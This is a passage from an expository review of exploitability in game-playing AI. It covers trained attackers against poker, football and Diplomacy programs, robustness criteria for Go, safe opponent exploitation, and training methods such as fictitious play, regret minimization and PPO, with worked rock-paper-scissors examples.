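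*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) used the same attack to compare ByteRL with a new program that looks ahead before it moves. The new program considers several possible sets of hidden cards, tests plans for its turn against each set and chooses the plan with the best average result. The two methods that track every possible hand would not work here, because the cards can be arranged in about 2¹⁰¹ ways at the start of a battle, far too many to list. Under the official time limit, the new program won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, compared with 26.8% without looking ahead.

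Rubin first repeated the published attack on ByteRL with 32 decks. The attacker won 90.1% of games at the end of training, close to the original 90.4%. With the same procedure, the attacker won only 61.9% of games against a version of the new program that imagined 16 sets of hidden cards, and 69.3% against one that imagined 64. ByteRL and the 16-set version are nearly even against each other, but the attacker's win rates against them differed by about 28 percentage points.

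The comparison is imperfect because the new program knew which cards were in its opponent's deck during the attack tests, while the 50.5% head-to-head result that Rubin sets beside the 61.9% came from a version that had to guess. Knowing the deck raised the program's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6% in a similar test, so the attacked program was probably somewhat better than an even match for ByteRL. Rubin also ran each attack only once and did not attack the version that won 51.35%.

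Both programs are exploitable on these decks, since an attacker beat each of them more than half the time. The evidence that the new program is less exploitable is weaker. The 28 points are the difference between two lower bounds, and a better attacker might raise the smaller bound by more than the larger one. Haluška and Schmid developed the procedure against ByteRL, so it may work better against ByteRL than against a program that looks ahead.

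### Searching for positions

Looking for single positions that the target handles badly can be easier than training an attacker to find a whole way of playing that wins. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for such positions with TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football and had trained for 45 days on a large computing system.

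A position in their search is the locations of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The team divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball location and compared TiZero with 51 other policies, of which 48 were earlier versions of TiZero and three were the game's built-in opponents. For each cell and comparison policy, the search kept the worst position it had found for TiZero so far. It repeatedly took a saved position, moved the players and the ball slightly at random, and replaced the saved position in the relevant cell if the new one was worse.

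The team scored each position by playing two short games from it, one with the comparison policy against TiZero and one with TiZero against itself. A goal for the first side counts as 1 and a goal against it as −1. The score is the first game's result minus the second's, averaged over four repetitions. If a weaker policy scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, TiZero has missed an opportunity. The comparison policies are not perfect, so TiZero's mistake may be worse than the score indicates.

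The method only needs to run the target from chosen positions, without access to its internal workings. TiZero did slightly better than the comparison policies on average in positions chosen at random, but a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions the search found. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and had trouble stopping an attacker who walked past them with the ball.

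These results don't measure exploitability, because an opponent can't place all 20 players wherever it likes. Some of the positions may never come up in a match, and the search doesn't show how an opponent could reach them. The scores are probably also somewhat too high, since the search keeps the worst of many positions after testing each in four games, and goals depend partly on luck. The walking attacker is the most useful finding, because any opponent could copy it in an ordinary match.

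### A weak attacker or a strong target

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) used trained attackers to track the progress of Solly, a program that plays a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many times some digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a claim, the player who made it collects one unit from each opponent if it is true and pays each opponent one unit if it is false.

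In the three-player game, the team froze copies of Solly from different stages of its training and trained a separate attacker for each seat, with Solly in the other two. Attackers earned about 1.0 unit per round against a copy from very early in training and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful claim would earn 2. The results were similar in all three seats.

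Solly may have become harder to exploit, or its remaining mistakes may have been too subtle for the same attacker to find, since a beginner's mistakes are easier to spot. The chess and ByteRL results make the second explanation a serious possibility, because in both cases attackers earned little from targets that were known to be weak or had lost heavily to other attackers. Dewey and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, meaning that a best response would earn at least 0.25 per round from the finished program. The falling curve doesn't show how much more it would earn.

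The fall is still informative, because opponents with similar resources would also find the later versions harder to beat. But in a three-player game, even a true best-response score would not measure the danger of two opponents adapting together. The team's attackers always played alone against two copies of Solly.

*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes testing simulated electricity markets by retraining one trader at a time while the others stay fixed. If the retrained traders gain little, researchers can treat the outcome as close to a Nash equilibrium under this proposal. That conclusion is justified only if each retrained trader comes close to a best response, because a weak attacker would also gain little.

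### Checking the attacker

**Using several attackers.** *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of thousands of interacting programs, trains three attackers by different methods and reports the highest score. Two of them each reached at least 94% of the third's score, so the result didn't depend much on which was used. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) keeps a group of candidate attackers while the target is still changing, and uses whichever is earning the most. Martin and Sandholm found that the other candidates could stop improving if only the best one learned, so they train every candidate but give the better ones more training. Attackers that reach similar scores may still miss the same weakness, particularly if they have the same design.

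It is useful to train attackers from several starting points, because Haluška and Schmid's results show how much the choice can matter. An imitation of the target was a good start in their game because it already played well enough to win some games, and the chess attacker might have benefited from something similar. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting with a network trained to predict the results of the target's games against itself.

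Researchers can check whether an attacker is strong enough by enlarging its network or training it longer. Dewey and colleagues tried an attacker with layers four times as large, and it earned no more. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, the attackers' scores changed by less than 1% over the last 50 of 200 rounds of training. These checks make it less likely that the attacker was too small or stopped training too early. They can't rule out that it had settled on a mediocre strategy, since more of the same training may never change that strategy.

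Giving an attacker more resources should never make its attack worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for tests of image classifiers and similar systems, advises researchers to confirm that attacks succeed more often when the attacker is allowed to do more. Local best response failed this check against the Hyperborean programs, winning less with 56 bet sizes than with only folding and calling. This suggested that the attacker was playing badly, and the much larger winnings in the last column of that table confirmed it.

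Researchers can test an attacker on a simple, weak target whose exact exploitability is known, to see how much of it the attacker finds. Lisý and Bowling did this with a player who always calls, in a poker game where each side has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the cards are out and bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so it earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Their attacker, local best response, earned 34 when it could bet from the start, 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round.

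Timbers and colleagues compared their learned attacker with local best response on three simple targets in two-player hold'em. The table gives winnings in big blinds, summed over the two seats.

| Target | Best response wins | Found by local best response | Found by learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 99.1% | 69% |
| Moves at random | 8.80 | 64.6% | 98.9% |

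Local best response does well against the player who always calls because its assumption that nobody will bet again is correct for that player. Against random moves, it needs to look more than one move ahead. Each attacker found nearly all of the weakness in two targets but missed about a third of it in the other, which is a good reason to use both.

This kind of test works best when the known weakness is large. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker programs to profit from weak opponents, reports each program's winnings as a share of what an exact best response would win. It leaves out an almost perfect opponent because a best response would win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand from it, too little to distinguish from luck.

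An attacker that beats a poker player who always calls may still miss a subtler flaw in a good program. A better test would use a target that resembles the real one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test for image classifiers that are supposed to resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. The researchers kept almost all of the classifier but replaced its final stage with one trained so that some small change was certain to alter the answer. They then ran the original attack on the altered classifier. If the attack missed this known weakness, its failure against the original classifier was not evidence that the original was robust.

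The team applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed it. One of these attacks found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. After the team fixed a mistake in the attack's code and let it run longer, it found the weakness every time and cut the real classifier's accuracy from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but aimed it at the wrong answer, and the other faced a planted weakness that even random changes could usually find. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be sound. An equivalent test for a game-playing program would alter the target so that it makes one serious mistake in an uncommon situation, then check whether the attacker learns to create that situation. Rubin did a simpler check of the same kind when he repeated the ByteRL attack, showing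 that it worked on a target with a known weakness before he used it on a new one.

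## Choosing a criterion when perfect play is out of reach

Cepheus needed the equivalent of 900 years of computing to bring its exploitability close to zero, in a game small enough to measure this exactly. Nobody has built a no-limit poker or Go player that is as hard to exploit, and attackers have found ways to beat strong programs in both games. A designer therefore has to decide which weaknesses to accept, based on who the opponents are and how serious a loss would be.

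### Robustness for imperfect systems

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) proposed three definitions of robustness for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They think the ideas also apply to other AI systems.

A system is human-robust if it never loses through a blunder that a competent person would have avoided. More precisely, an imagined all-knowing observer may hand some of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know how the game will turn out. The system fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "deliberately" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners in Go waste turns capturing stones that are already lost, which can happen to block an attack.

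The definition applies only to a chosen set of opponents, because no program could pass against every possible one. Tseng and colleagues give the example of an opponent that plays far better than the system but resigns as soon as a person takes over. The definition also ignores any mistake that people would make too, so a human-robust program could still lose every game to an attacker who exploits a flaw too subtle for people to see. Nobody can examine every position, so in practice a pass means that nobody has found a failure yet.

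Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the target at some chosen rate, such as half the time, while using no more computation per move than the target does. There is no fixed threshold, so the designer might require more computation than any likely attacker has. For a win rate of half, the figure can't exceed the computation used to train the target, because a copy of the target wins half its games against the original. It falls to zero if the attacker can obtain the target's network.

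Researchers can only put an upper limit on the computation needed to beat a system, because an attack that needs less than the ones they tried may exist. Local best response, which needs no training, beat four competition poker programs, so those programs would score close to zero on this measure. It also leaves out what happens after the first successful attack. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could carry out by hand several of the attacks their trained programs used, with no computation.

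Inference-compute robustness is the ability to overcome a weakness by thinking longer. It is measured by how quickly the target's win rate against an attacker rises as the target's search budget grows. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the target improves against a copy of itself whose budget stays fixed. If the target improves much more slowly against the attacker, extra thinking makes it a better player without correcting the weakness. The win rates themselves also matter, because a program that always beats an attacker and one that always loses to it both show no improvement. Thinking longer also takes more time and money, and anyone who gives the system less time to think gets a weaker version.

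A system can do well by one definition of robustness and badly by another. Some repaired Go programs overcame certain attacks by searching more, but those attacks took little compute to train and exploited blunders that an amateur would avoid.

### Profit and risk

These definitions deal only with losses. A poker player or a trader also wants to profit from other people's mistakes, and an equilibrium policy is poor at that. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured the difference in limit hold'em. One of the test opponents, a failed experimental program called A60, could lose more than 2,000 milliblinds per hand, but a near-equilibrium program won only 93 per hand from it.

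The team then recorded about five million hands played by each opponent, built a model of that opponent's play and computed a best response to the model. The best response to A60 won 2,170 milliblinds per hand from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other seven opponents. A60, though weak, beat every best response computed for a different opponent.

A restricted Nash response is a compromise. The designer assumes the opponent will follow the model on some fraction of hands and play any strategy on the rest, including the most damaging one. The response is the designer's equilibrium strategy in this modified game.

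In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the designer's model is the 40/30/30 player from earlier, and the designer expects the model to hold on 90% of throws. The opponent then throws rock at least 36% of the time, whatever it does on the other 10%. The restricted Nash response is to throw paper two times in three and rock one time in three. Against the model, paper earns 0.1 per throw and rock earns 0, so the policy earns 0.067. The worst-case opponent always throws scissors, which wins two-thirds of the time and loses one-third of the time, so the policy loses 0.333 per throw.

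| Policy | Earned per throw from the 40/30/30 player | Worst-case loss per throw |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The compromise earns two-thirds of the profit of always throwing paper, with one-third of the risk. If the designer's confidence in the model is below five-sixths, the restricted response is to play rock, paper and scissors equally often, because the opponent has enough throws not fixed by the model to cancel its excess of rock. Above about 95%, the response is to throw paper every time.

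Choosing at random between the two extreme policies works less well. A player who throws paper one-third of the time and otherwise picks each move with equal probability has the same worst-case loss, 0.333, but earns only 0.033 from the model. Johanson and colleagues proved more generally that no policy with the same worst-case loss as the restricted Nash response earns more against the model.

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed limiting the worst-case loss to a chosen amount and maximising profit within that limit. Solving that problem directly was infeasible even in games of moderate size. The restricted version is an ordinary equilibrium calculation, which took less than a day for a simplified form of hold'em. The table gives results in milliblinds per hand for four of the opponents, with the worst-case loss set to about 100.

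| Opponent modelled | Near-equilibrium program wins | Best response wins | Restricted response wins | Best response's worst result against the other opponents | Restricted response's worst result against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −701 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −557 | −29 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −97 | −28 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −231 | −23 |

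The last two columns cover only eight opponents, none of them built to attack these policies. The limit of 100 also applied only within the simplified game, which treats similar hands as identical. Exact calculations for slightly later programs gave much higher figures in the full game, so the true worst cases for these policies were probably well above 100.

Johanson and colleagues also tested the approach against opponents they had not modelled. They built a player that chose among four restricted responses according to which was winning. In matches of 1,000 hands, it won more from two such opponents, both competition entrants, than the near-equilibrium program did. A player built the same way from four best responses did poorly against those entrants.

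### Exploiting an opponent without extra risk

A player using a restricted response accepts some risk in return for profit. An earlier paper had conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without putting its equilibrium payoff at risk. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found algorithms that avoid this risk, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The algorithms rely on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium player. The player can then risk as much as the opponent has given away and still expect to do no worse than with equilibrium play.

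Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw averages 0 against a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. If the game had a fourth throw that lost to all the others, that player would gain a point whenever the opponent used it, and could then risk that point by throwing paper once to try to exploit a rock habit.

Lucky wins don't count as gifts, and a player who risks them can lose on average. Suppose a player first throws rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and, after any win, risks the point by throwing paper. An opponent who always throws scissors breaks even on average in the first throw but takes a point in the second whenever the player won the first, so the player loses an average of a third of a point over the two throws. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) relaxes the requirement slightly, combining equilibrium play with a learning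 method to exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games "with essentially no expected risk".

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the risk by checking each policy before using it. Their program for Leduc poker starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. When the counts differ from equilibrium by more than chance can explain, the program adds the difference to its model and computes restricted responses at several levels of confidence. It then measures the exploitability of each response by calculating an exact best response to it, and uses the response only if its exploitability is at most 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model can reduce the program's profit, but it can't raise the program's exploitability above that limit.

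Against 24 scripted opponents, the program averaged 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800-hand matches, while best responses would have earned 1.169. Another program used the same model but played a best response to it half the time and an equilibrium policy otherwise. It earned slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors when a player chooses at random between playing each move a third of the time and always playing paper.

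The limit matters most against an opponent who pretends to be weak. In one test, the opponent made obvious mistakes until the program began to exploit them, then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same program without the limit lost 1.25.

The program is slow to act when an opponent's mistakes are small and spread over many decisions. It found enough evidence to act against only one of 12 such opponents in 800 hands, and against seven of the 12 in 5,000 hands. The check also needs a game small enough for exact calculation, since using a trained attacker instead would give no guarantee.

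Poker players don't show their cards when they fold, so some of the evidence about how they play stays hidden. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) shows that a program that learns only from revealed hands can grow more certain of a wrong model. For example, one opponent might fold half its weak hands and none of its strong ones, while another does the reverse. If weak and strong hands are equally common, both fold a quarter of the time, so their folds look the same even though they require different responses.

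Guo's method chooses a policy that plays hands through to the point where players show their cards, while limiting its worst-case loss. The program can then infer how often the opponent folds. If an opponent is dealt 50 weak hands in every 100 and shows 25 after a bet, it must have folded the other 25. In a simulation of one million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, this raised the profit the method could guarantee by about 43%. The method assumes that the opponent's policy doesn't change while the program collects evidence, but the loss limit holds even if it does.

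### AlphaExploitem

The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* learns from training when to depart from equilibrium, with no explicit limit on risk. Its input includes its cards, the bets in the current hand, and a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Its training opponents included strong past versions of itself, which encouraged sound play, and scripted weak players, such as one that always calls and another that nearly always raises.

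The researchers tested it in Kuhn and Leduc poker against the scripted players from training and against new ones. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column is the average of the best-response values the researchers calculated for each opponent.

| Opponents | AlphaExploitem | Same agent without the record of earlier hands | Equilibrium player | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
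| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as an equilibrium player, and about half its winnings depended on remembering earlier hands. Relative to equilibrium play, it did nearly as well against new opponents, so it had not simply memorised the ones in training. It also took a larger share of the available profit than Li and Huang's program, but the comparison is loose because AlphaExploitem's opponents made cruder mistakes and it had trained against many of them.

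The researchers then tested the agent against an equilibrium policy to check that it had not become weak. In Leduc poker, its losses shrank during training and ended close to zero. They concluded that its gains had not made its play less sound.

That check can't establish robustness, because even a nearly perfect opponent wins little from a badly flawed program, as Cepheus's matches showed. The researchers did not train an attacker against AlphaExploitem or calculate a best response to it. All but one of their scripted test opponents kept to a fixed policy, and the other, in Kuhn poker, alternated between two styles every 50 hands. An opponent that played badly on purpose and then exploited the agent's adjustment would be a much harder test, because it could manipulate the memory that produces the agent's profits.

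### Three or more players

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy can lose on average. Suppose three people secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gives each of the others a point. If all three match, the scores don't change.

Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium policy here. When the other two players toss coins, heads and tails both average 0, so nobody gains by switching. Everyone choosing heads every time is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to tails would lose two points.

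Now suppose one player tosses a coin while the other two always choose heads. All three are following equilibrium policies, but from different equilibria. The coin-tosser is the odd one out half the time and loses one point per round on average. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because equilibrium policies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together.

The coin-tosser could recover by switching to heads, but not if the other two had agreed on a secret list of random choices and both followed it. It would lose one point per round on average whatever it did, and each ally, watched separately, would look exactly like a fair coin. A designer could treat the two allies as a single opponent, which would restore the two-player guarantee, but the best guaranteed result in this game would be a loss of one point per round.

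Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat human experts at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) suggest that extra players matter less in poker than in many other games because players often fold early, leaving only two in the hand, and because the rules strictly forbid collusion. Pluribus's success is therefore evidence that it plays well against experts acting separately, but not strong evidence of how well it would do against players who secretly cooperated.

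In Diplomacy, nobody can win without help from other players. Anthony and colleagues trained programs for the version without negotiation. One that imitated human players scored 0.8% against six copies of their strongest type of program. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%.

The team then measured exploitability by putting an attacker in one seat and copies of the target in the other six. On each turn, the attacker sampled possible moves for itself and the other players, estimated the value of the resulting positions with a trained network, and chose the move with the highest average value. It looked only one turn ahead, so its score is a lower bound on what a best response could achieve. The strongest attackers won 48% of the time, more than three times an equal share.

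Training made the programs harder to beat for attackers that had only a few samples of the target's play and general knowledge of the game. The strongest attack, which used the target's own networks, remained about as effective throughout training. The experiment did not test two attackers working together, which could do more damage than either could alone. For a game like Diplomacy, a designer's criterion has to specify how many seats attackers may hold and whether they may coordinate.

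### Whether worst-case criteria are too pessimistic

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the traditional standard of safety is too strict. In large games, even a program that doesn't try to exploit anyone is exploitable, because perfect play is too hard to compute. They propose that adapting to an opponent should leave a program no more exploitable than it would have been without adapting.

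Few real opponents can inflict a system's worst-case loss, which is a reason not to judge the system by that loss alone. Excessive caution also reduces winnings. In the 2007 poker experiments, the near-equilibrium program won 489 milliblinds per hand less from the opponent A60 than the restricted response did. *Rock Paper Scissors is Not Solved in Practice* reports that the best entries in contests between rock-paper-scissors programs won close to 80% of their matches. Playing each move a third of the time would win about half of the matches that had a winner.

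One objection to assuming limited opponents is that they don't stay limited. Anthony and colleagues note that people learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. Attackers can also copy one another, as they did after a weakness in KataGo became public, and a system with a fixed policy will keep making the same mistake in every running copy.

The choice of criterion depends largely on whether opponents can come back and whether they can share what they learn. Some exploitability is a reasonable trade for profit if a program plays 20 hands against a stranger it will never meet again. But if anyone can download and study the program, opponents will probably find and publish its flaws, so its worst case is a better guide than its average results against today's opponents.

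Even a strict limit on losses per game may allow large total losses. An opponent who wins 0.15 chips per hand, the most that Li and Huang's limit allows, would collect 1,500 chips over 10,000 hands. The limit has to be small enough for the number of games the system will play, including games against many people using the same method.

Ge and colleagues' criterion prevents adaptation from making a program more exploitable, but it accepts whatever weakness the original program had. An adaptive version of one of the poker programs that lost heavily to local best response could satisfy the criterion and still lose just as heavily. A designer still has to check that the original program was safe enough.

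## Training a system to be hard to exploit

Self-play is the usual way to train a strong game-playing program, but it does not by itself make the program hard to exploit. Several methods correct this, and idealised versions of them approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Large systems use approximations of these methods, and for most of those systems nobody can calculate the worst-case performance.

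### Why plain self-play goes in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only to beat the latest version of itself cycles through the three throws. Whenever training stops, an opponent can beat the finished program every time with the same throw.

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, instead plays the best response to the average of all past versions. The table shows ten rounds of both methods. When two throws are equally good, the fictitious-play program picks the one it did not throw last.

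| Round | Plain self-play | Fictitious play | Fictitious play's total rock–paper–scissors | Exploitability of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1–0–0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1–1–0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1–2–0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1–2–1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1–2–2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1–2–3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | 2–2–3 | 0.14 |
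| 8 | Paper | Rock | 3–2–3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 4–2–3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Rock | Paper | 4–3–3 | 0.10 |

The two methods first differ in round 3. Plain self-play responds to the latest throw, paper, with scissors. Fictitious play responds to a mixture of half rock and half paper, against which rock averages −0.5, scissors 0 and paper +0.5, so it throws paper again. After ten rounds its average is the 40/30/30 player from the earlier examples. In this game, its exploitability after n rounds is 1/n. If it broke ties by repeating its last throw, its exploitability would fall much more slowly, to 0.08 instead of 0.01 after 100 rounds.

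The plain program's throws also average out to equal thirds after nine rounds, but only because the payoffs are symmetrical. If a win with rock were worth 2 points instead of 1, perfect play would be paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Plain self-play would still cycle evenly, and an opponent who always threw rock would gain a third of a point per throw against its average strategy. Fictitious play would approach the correct proportions.

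Programs that learn in small steps can circle too. Martin and Sandholm give a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first receives x times y from the second. The solution is for both to pick 0. If both numbers start positive, the first player raises x while the second lowers y. Once y drops below zero, the first player starts lowering x, and when x also becomes negative, the second player starts raising y. With a step size of 0.1, each step takes the pair about 0.5% further from the solution.

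According to Martin and Sandholm, the circling happens because the second player has to relearn its reply whenever x changes sign. One of their remedies is to train a separate network that takes the current policies as input and outputs a reply. The network can keep the replies it has already learned, so it can still exploit an old weakness if the policy changes briefly and then changes back.

### Practising against past versions

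Fictitious play produces an average of a program's past versions. In a game with many moves, playing the average means choosing one past version at random before each game and using it until the game ends. The newest version alone may be no safer than the newest version from plain self-play. In round 10 of the table, for example, it always throws paper. Developers either keep all the past versions or train a second network to imitate the average, as in neural fictitious self-play.

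Each round also requires a new best response, which in a large game means a full run of reinforcement learning. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that much of the practice may be wasted, because some past versions are too weak or too strong to teach the learner anything.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) chose a learner's training opponents according to how often it beat them. One rule gives each past version a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the learner's win rate against it and p sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. If p is 2 and the learner beats three past versions 100%, 50% and 10% of the time, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.81, so it plays about three-quarters of its games against the version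 that beats it most and none against the one it always beats. If it played all past versions equally often, it could ignore a rare strategy that defeats it, since losing a small fraction of games barely lowers its average win rate. For struggling learners, they used a second rule, with weight x(1 − x), which favours opponents near the learner's own level.

Training a program against its earlier versions can slow its progress. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a program for the card game Big 2 that trained against its current version did better in all three tests than one that trained against earlier versions, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The paper suggests that a wider range of opponents might improve robustness over longer training. Its tests measured average results against particular opponents, so they don't show whether training against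 earlier versions made the program harder to exploit.

### Building up a set of policies

Double oracle also computes a best response in each round, but it chooses the opponent differently. It keeps a set of policies, computes a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players may use only those policies, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, starting with "always rock", it first adds "always paper". With only those two available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so it next adds "always scissors". With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the method stops.

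Before then, adding policies may not reduce exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium after the first addition is "always paper", which loses to scissors every time and so is as exploitable as "always rock". The equilibrium guarantees a good result only against policies already in the set, and a large game may need an enormous number of policies.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the version for large games. It trains each best response by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs by playing the policies against each other. PSRO is part of a broader approach in which researchers build a small model of a complicated game from simulated matches. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey this approach in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* and warn that such a model usually covers only some of the possible strategies and that its payoffs contain sampling error. An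 equilibrium of the model can therefore lose badly in the real game to a strategy missing from the model.

### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimization, the method used to train Cepheus, works without computing best responses. Cepheus instead kept running totals of regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by choosing a different option. Suppose a program throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so the regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have won, so the regret for scissors is 2. The program now chooses options in proportion to their total regret, so it plays paper one time in three and scissors two times in three.

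If the opponent then throws rock, this mixture earns −1/3 on average, while rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. Adding the new regrets to the old ones gives totals of 1/3 for rock, 7/3 for paper and 4/3 for scissors. On the next throw, the program plays rock with probability 1/12, paper with probability 7/12 and scissors with probability 4/12.

In a game with several moves, the method weights each regret by how likely the deal and the opponent's moves are to lead to the information state where it arises. This weighting is called "counterfactual" because it assumes the player was trying to reach that state. When both sides of a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their average policies over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium.

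Rudolph and colleagues compared exact versions of these methods on small board games with hidden moves. The table gives exploitability after 512 rounds. The discounted version shrinks old regret totals as it runs, so early mistakes matter less.

| Game | Fictitious play | Regret minimization | Discounted regret minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
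| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

These exact methods visit every situation in the game, which is impossible in larger games. A program that samples games instead has to correct for how rarely it reaches some situations. If it reaches a situation once in a million games, the simplest correction multiplies what it learned there by a million. Its estimates then vary so much that a neural network has trouble learning from them. A newer method, ESCHER, avoids the correction by exploring with moves chosen uniformly at random. According to Rudolph and colleagues, this makes it hard for the program to see enough of the situations that matter.

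### Rewarding randomness and limiting each step

Policy-gradient methods make a move more likely when it has led to good results. Used alone in self-play, they tend to circle or behave chaotically. *Magnetic mirror descent*, a 2023 method that Rudolph and colleagues take as their model, stabilises them with two penalties. For each update, it chooses the policy with the highest value of

average payoff − α × (distance from a fixed reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy).

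The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The reference policy usually chooses every move equally often, so the α penalty rewards randomness. The last penalty keeps each update small, and η is the step size.

Suppose the 40/30/30 player practises against itself with α = 0.5 and η = 1. After six updates it throws rock 32% of the time and paper and scissors 34% each, and its exploitability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02. With α = 0, after six updates it throws rock 20% of the time and paper and scissors 40% each, and its exploitability has risen to about 0.2. Rock-paper-scissors makes the method look better than it is, because perfect play in that game is completely random. In most games a constant reward for randomness pulls the policy away from perfect play, so the designer has to reduce the reward over time or accept some error.

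Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used general-purpose learning method, has similar features. It can include a bonus for randomness, and it limits how much each update changes the policy. Researchers studying games with hidden information had mostly treated PPO as a weak baseline, but Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier teams had tuned it badly.

### The comparison of seven methods

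To test this, Rudolph and colleagues ran seven methods on the five games for which they had written software that computes exploitability exactly. Three were general policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a PPO variant called PPG. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD, which DeepMind developed for the board game Stratego.

For each combination of game and method, the team tried 50 settings with three random starts each, a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each combination with ten new random starts, adding 1,750 runs, so that a setting could not come out best merely because it had been lucky the first time. Every run lasted ten million steps.

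The three general methods did best and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO sometimes found perfect play in 3×3 Dark Hex but failed with the same settings from other random starts. In the four board games, its median exploitability across the first 50 settings was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 means losing every game to a best response. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

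Low default weights on the reward for randomness probably explain much of PPO's earlier poor reputation. The general methods did best when this reward had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who kept the default would have trained a much more exploitable program and might have blamed the method.

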